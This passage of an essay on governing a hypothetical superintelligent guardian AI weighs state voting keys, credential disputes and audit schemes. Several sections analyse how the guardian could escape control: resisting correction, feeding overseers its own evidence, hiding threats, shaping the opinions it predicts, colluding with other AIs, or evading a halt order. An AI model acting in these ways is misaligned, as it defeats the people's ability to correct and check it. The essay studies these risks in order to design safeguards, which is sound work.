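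All of this also assumes that the guardian accepts the controls. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three ways a superintelligent system might accept correction. It could value being corrected, which would mean that someone had solved the alignment problem. Its design could make resistance impossible however intelligent it is, but nobody has demonstrated such a design. Or it could be too weak to resist, but then it wouldn't be the system the founders wanted. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system would conclude for itself that it should accept correction because people's trust helps it do its job. A governing body could hardly rely on the system reaching that conclusion.

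### Two governments and one key

A valid signature shows that somebody used a state's key, but not that this person had the right to vote for the state. The UN has the same problem with paper credentials. Its General Assembly appoints a nine-member Credentials Committee, which checks who may represent each country and normally asks only whether the right official signed their credentials.

That isn't enough when two governments claim the same seat. Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, but its ambassador in New York, Kyaw Moe Tun, opposed the coup and stayed. AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026) reports that the military-backed government announced in September 2026 that it had revoked the ambassador's status. On 2 December the committee, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, put off a decision,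 so the ambassador kept the seat, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). The Assembly had also put off decisions on Myanmar's seat and Afghanistan's in 2021, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*.

The IAEA faced the same two claimants in 2021 and also put off a decision. Its committee accredited neither side, "leaving the seat empty" until the UN committee gave guidance, according to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (2021). This left Myanmar without a representative in Vienna, whereas the UN's delay in New York kept the old envoy in place.

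A guardian's founders would have to choose among these defaults, and each has drawbacks. If every approver must sign, an empty seat means no rule can change until the dispute ends. In a council of nine that needs six votes, two empty seats leave seven voters, so two refusals can block a decision instead of four. If the old envoy keeps the key, someone with no power at home and no government to answer to helps direct the guardian, perhaps for years. If the key is kept in a ministry in the capital, whoever captures the building gets it, which gives soldiers another reason to attempt a coup.

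Keys could make a dispute over who represents a country harder to settle. The government in Taiwan held China's UN seat, with its veto, until the General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing in 1971. If the Security Council had run on keys that every permanent member had to use, it could not have replaced Taipei's key without Taipei's signature.

The founders could let a large majority of the other members cancel a state's key and issue a new one. This would have solved the problem of 1971, but it would also let that majority recognise a rival's exiled opposition and give it the vote. The founders could also split each state's key between, say, its president, parliament and supreme court, with any two needed to cast a vote. This would make it harder for coup leaders to take the state's vote, but it wouldn't stop a dictator who controls all three.

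Applying the credentials rule strictly is a problem even without a coup. In 2024 only 84 states had sent formal credentials by the time the committee met, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024). Another 106 had sent copies or letters, which the committee accepted on the understanding that the originals would follow. A machine that applied the written rule would have rejected more than half of the UN's members. If someone can waive the rule for the guardian, that person's key may give them more power than any state's key gives it.

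### When the guardian supplies the evidence

Nine genuine signatures are also worth little if all nine voters got their facts from the guardian. Rost examines a similar case, a superintelligent system that has a limited mandate and that people can override and must periodically reauthorise. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job, then tests the arrangement against six conditions for acceptable authority.

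| Condition | Rost's finding |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can follow the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Limited scope: it acts only where lower levels can't | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience: society copes if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |
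| Accountability: it answers for its actions | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct or stop it | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

The way the failures are connected matters most for a voting rule. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see the inflation rate, question the governor and appoint someone else. When one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together under a superintelligence, because all three depend on overseers being able to judge its work for themselves.

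Part of this follows from Rost's definition of a "radical" gap in ability, which is one where overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work. The paper analyses concepts, so it can't establish that a guardian would reach that point on every question. If the guardian reports a virus in a particular freezer, inspectors can open the freezer. They would have far more trouble checking a report that a research programme will produce a weapon in two years. They could not easily judge the guardian's past record either, because ten years without an attack might mean that it had stopped several or that nobody had tried.

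To see how much a few independent voters would help, suppose that three members of the earlier council of five repeat the guardian's verdict. The other two have their own inspectors and are each right 80% of the time. The table gives the chance that the council acts.

| Votes needed | The guardian reports a real threat | The guardian raises a false alarm | The guardian misses or hides a real threat |
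|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Four | 96% | 36% | 0% |
| Five | 64% | 4% | 0% |

If three votes are enough, the guardian in effect authorises itself, because three of the five members depend on it. Requiring four votes stops nearly two-thirds of its false alarms and misses few real threats. No threshold in the table helps with the last column, because the two independent members can never outvote the other three. They would need a separate right to order an inspection with two votes.

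Rost suggests having several superintelligent systems with different goals check one another. If two systems disagreed, the voters might not understand either side, but they could see the disagreement and delay anything irreversible. Agreement would be less reassuring, because systems that learned from similar data could make the same mistake, and systems able to communicate might cooperate against the people they serve.

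### Could the guardian predict the vote?

A guardian could also predict what most people would oppose, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would, and treat the prediction as a vote. Like Yudkowsky's proposal, this would be fast and would count the views of people in dictatorships, and it would leave no keys to steal or credentials to dispute. No existing institution works this way, so its merits and faults can only be inferred.

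Officials could use polls to check some of the guardian's predictions of public opinion. The guardian would record and seal its estimate for each of many decisions. Officials would then draw some of the decisions by lot and poll random samples of 1,000 people on them, which would measure opinion to within about three percentage points. If 5% of the estimates were badly wrong, checking 20 would give a 64% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, and checking 60 would give a 95% chance. Drawing the lots after the guardian has sealed its estimates would stop it from being careful only on the questions it expected officials to check.

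Predicting a majority works least well for the most important decisions. Officials can't ask the public about a secret raid beforehand, and people asked afterwards already know how it turned out. The guardian would also have to choose how to describe its plan to the people it imagined asking, and that choice could determine the answer it predicts. In Ghassim and Pauli's surveys, support for a world government depended heavily on how they described it.

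A guardian might also influence the opinions it was predicting, especially if people relied on it for news about threats. The samples would then show its forecasts to be very accurate, partly because it had shaped the opinions itself. Rost raises the deeper problem that the AI may be the only one able to tell whether any such measure still captures what people care about. In Goertzel's version, the guardian has to estimate what people would think if they knew about its plans in advance. Ordinary polls don't test that estimate, because most people would not know enough. A randomly chosen assembly with weeks to study a case would test it better, provided someone other than the guardian briefed its members.

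A predicted majority could still be useful as an extra check. The guardian would need the members' signatures to act, and even with them it would hold back and report to the members if it expected most people to object. An error in the prediction would then cause a missed threat but could never authorise an attack. The check should not apply to an order to halt, because a faulty guardian could then keep running by predicting that most people would oppose the halt.
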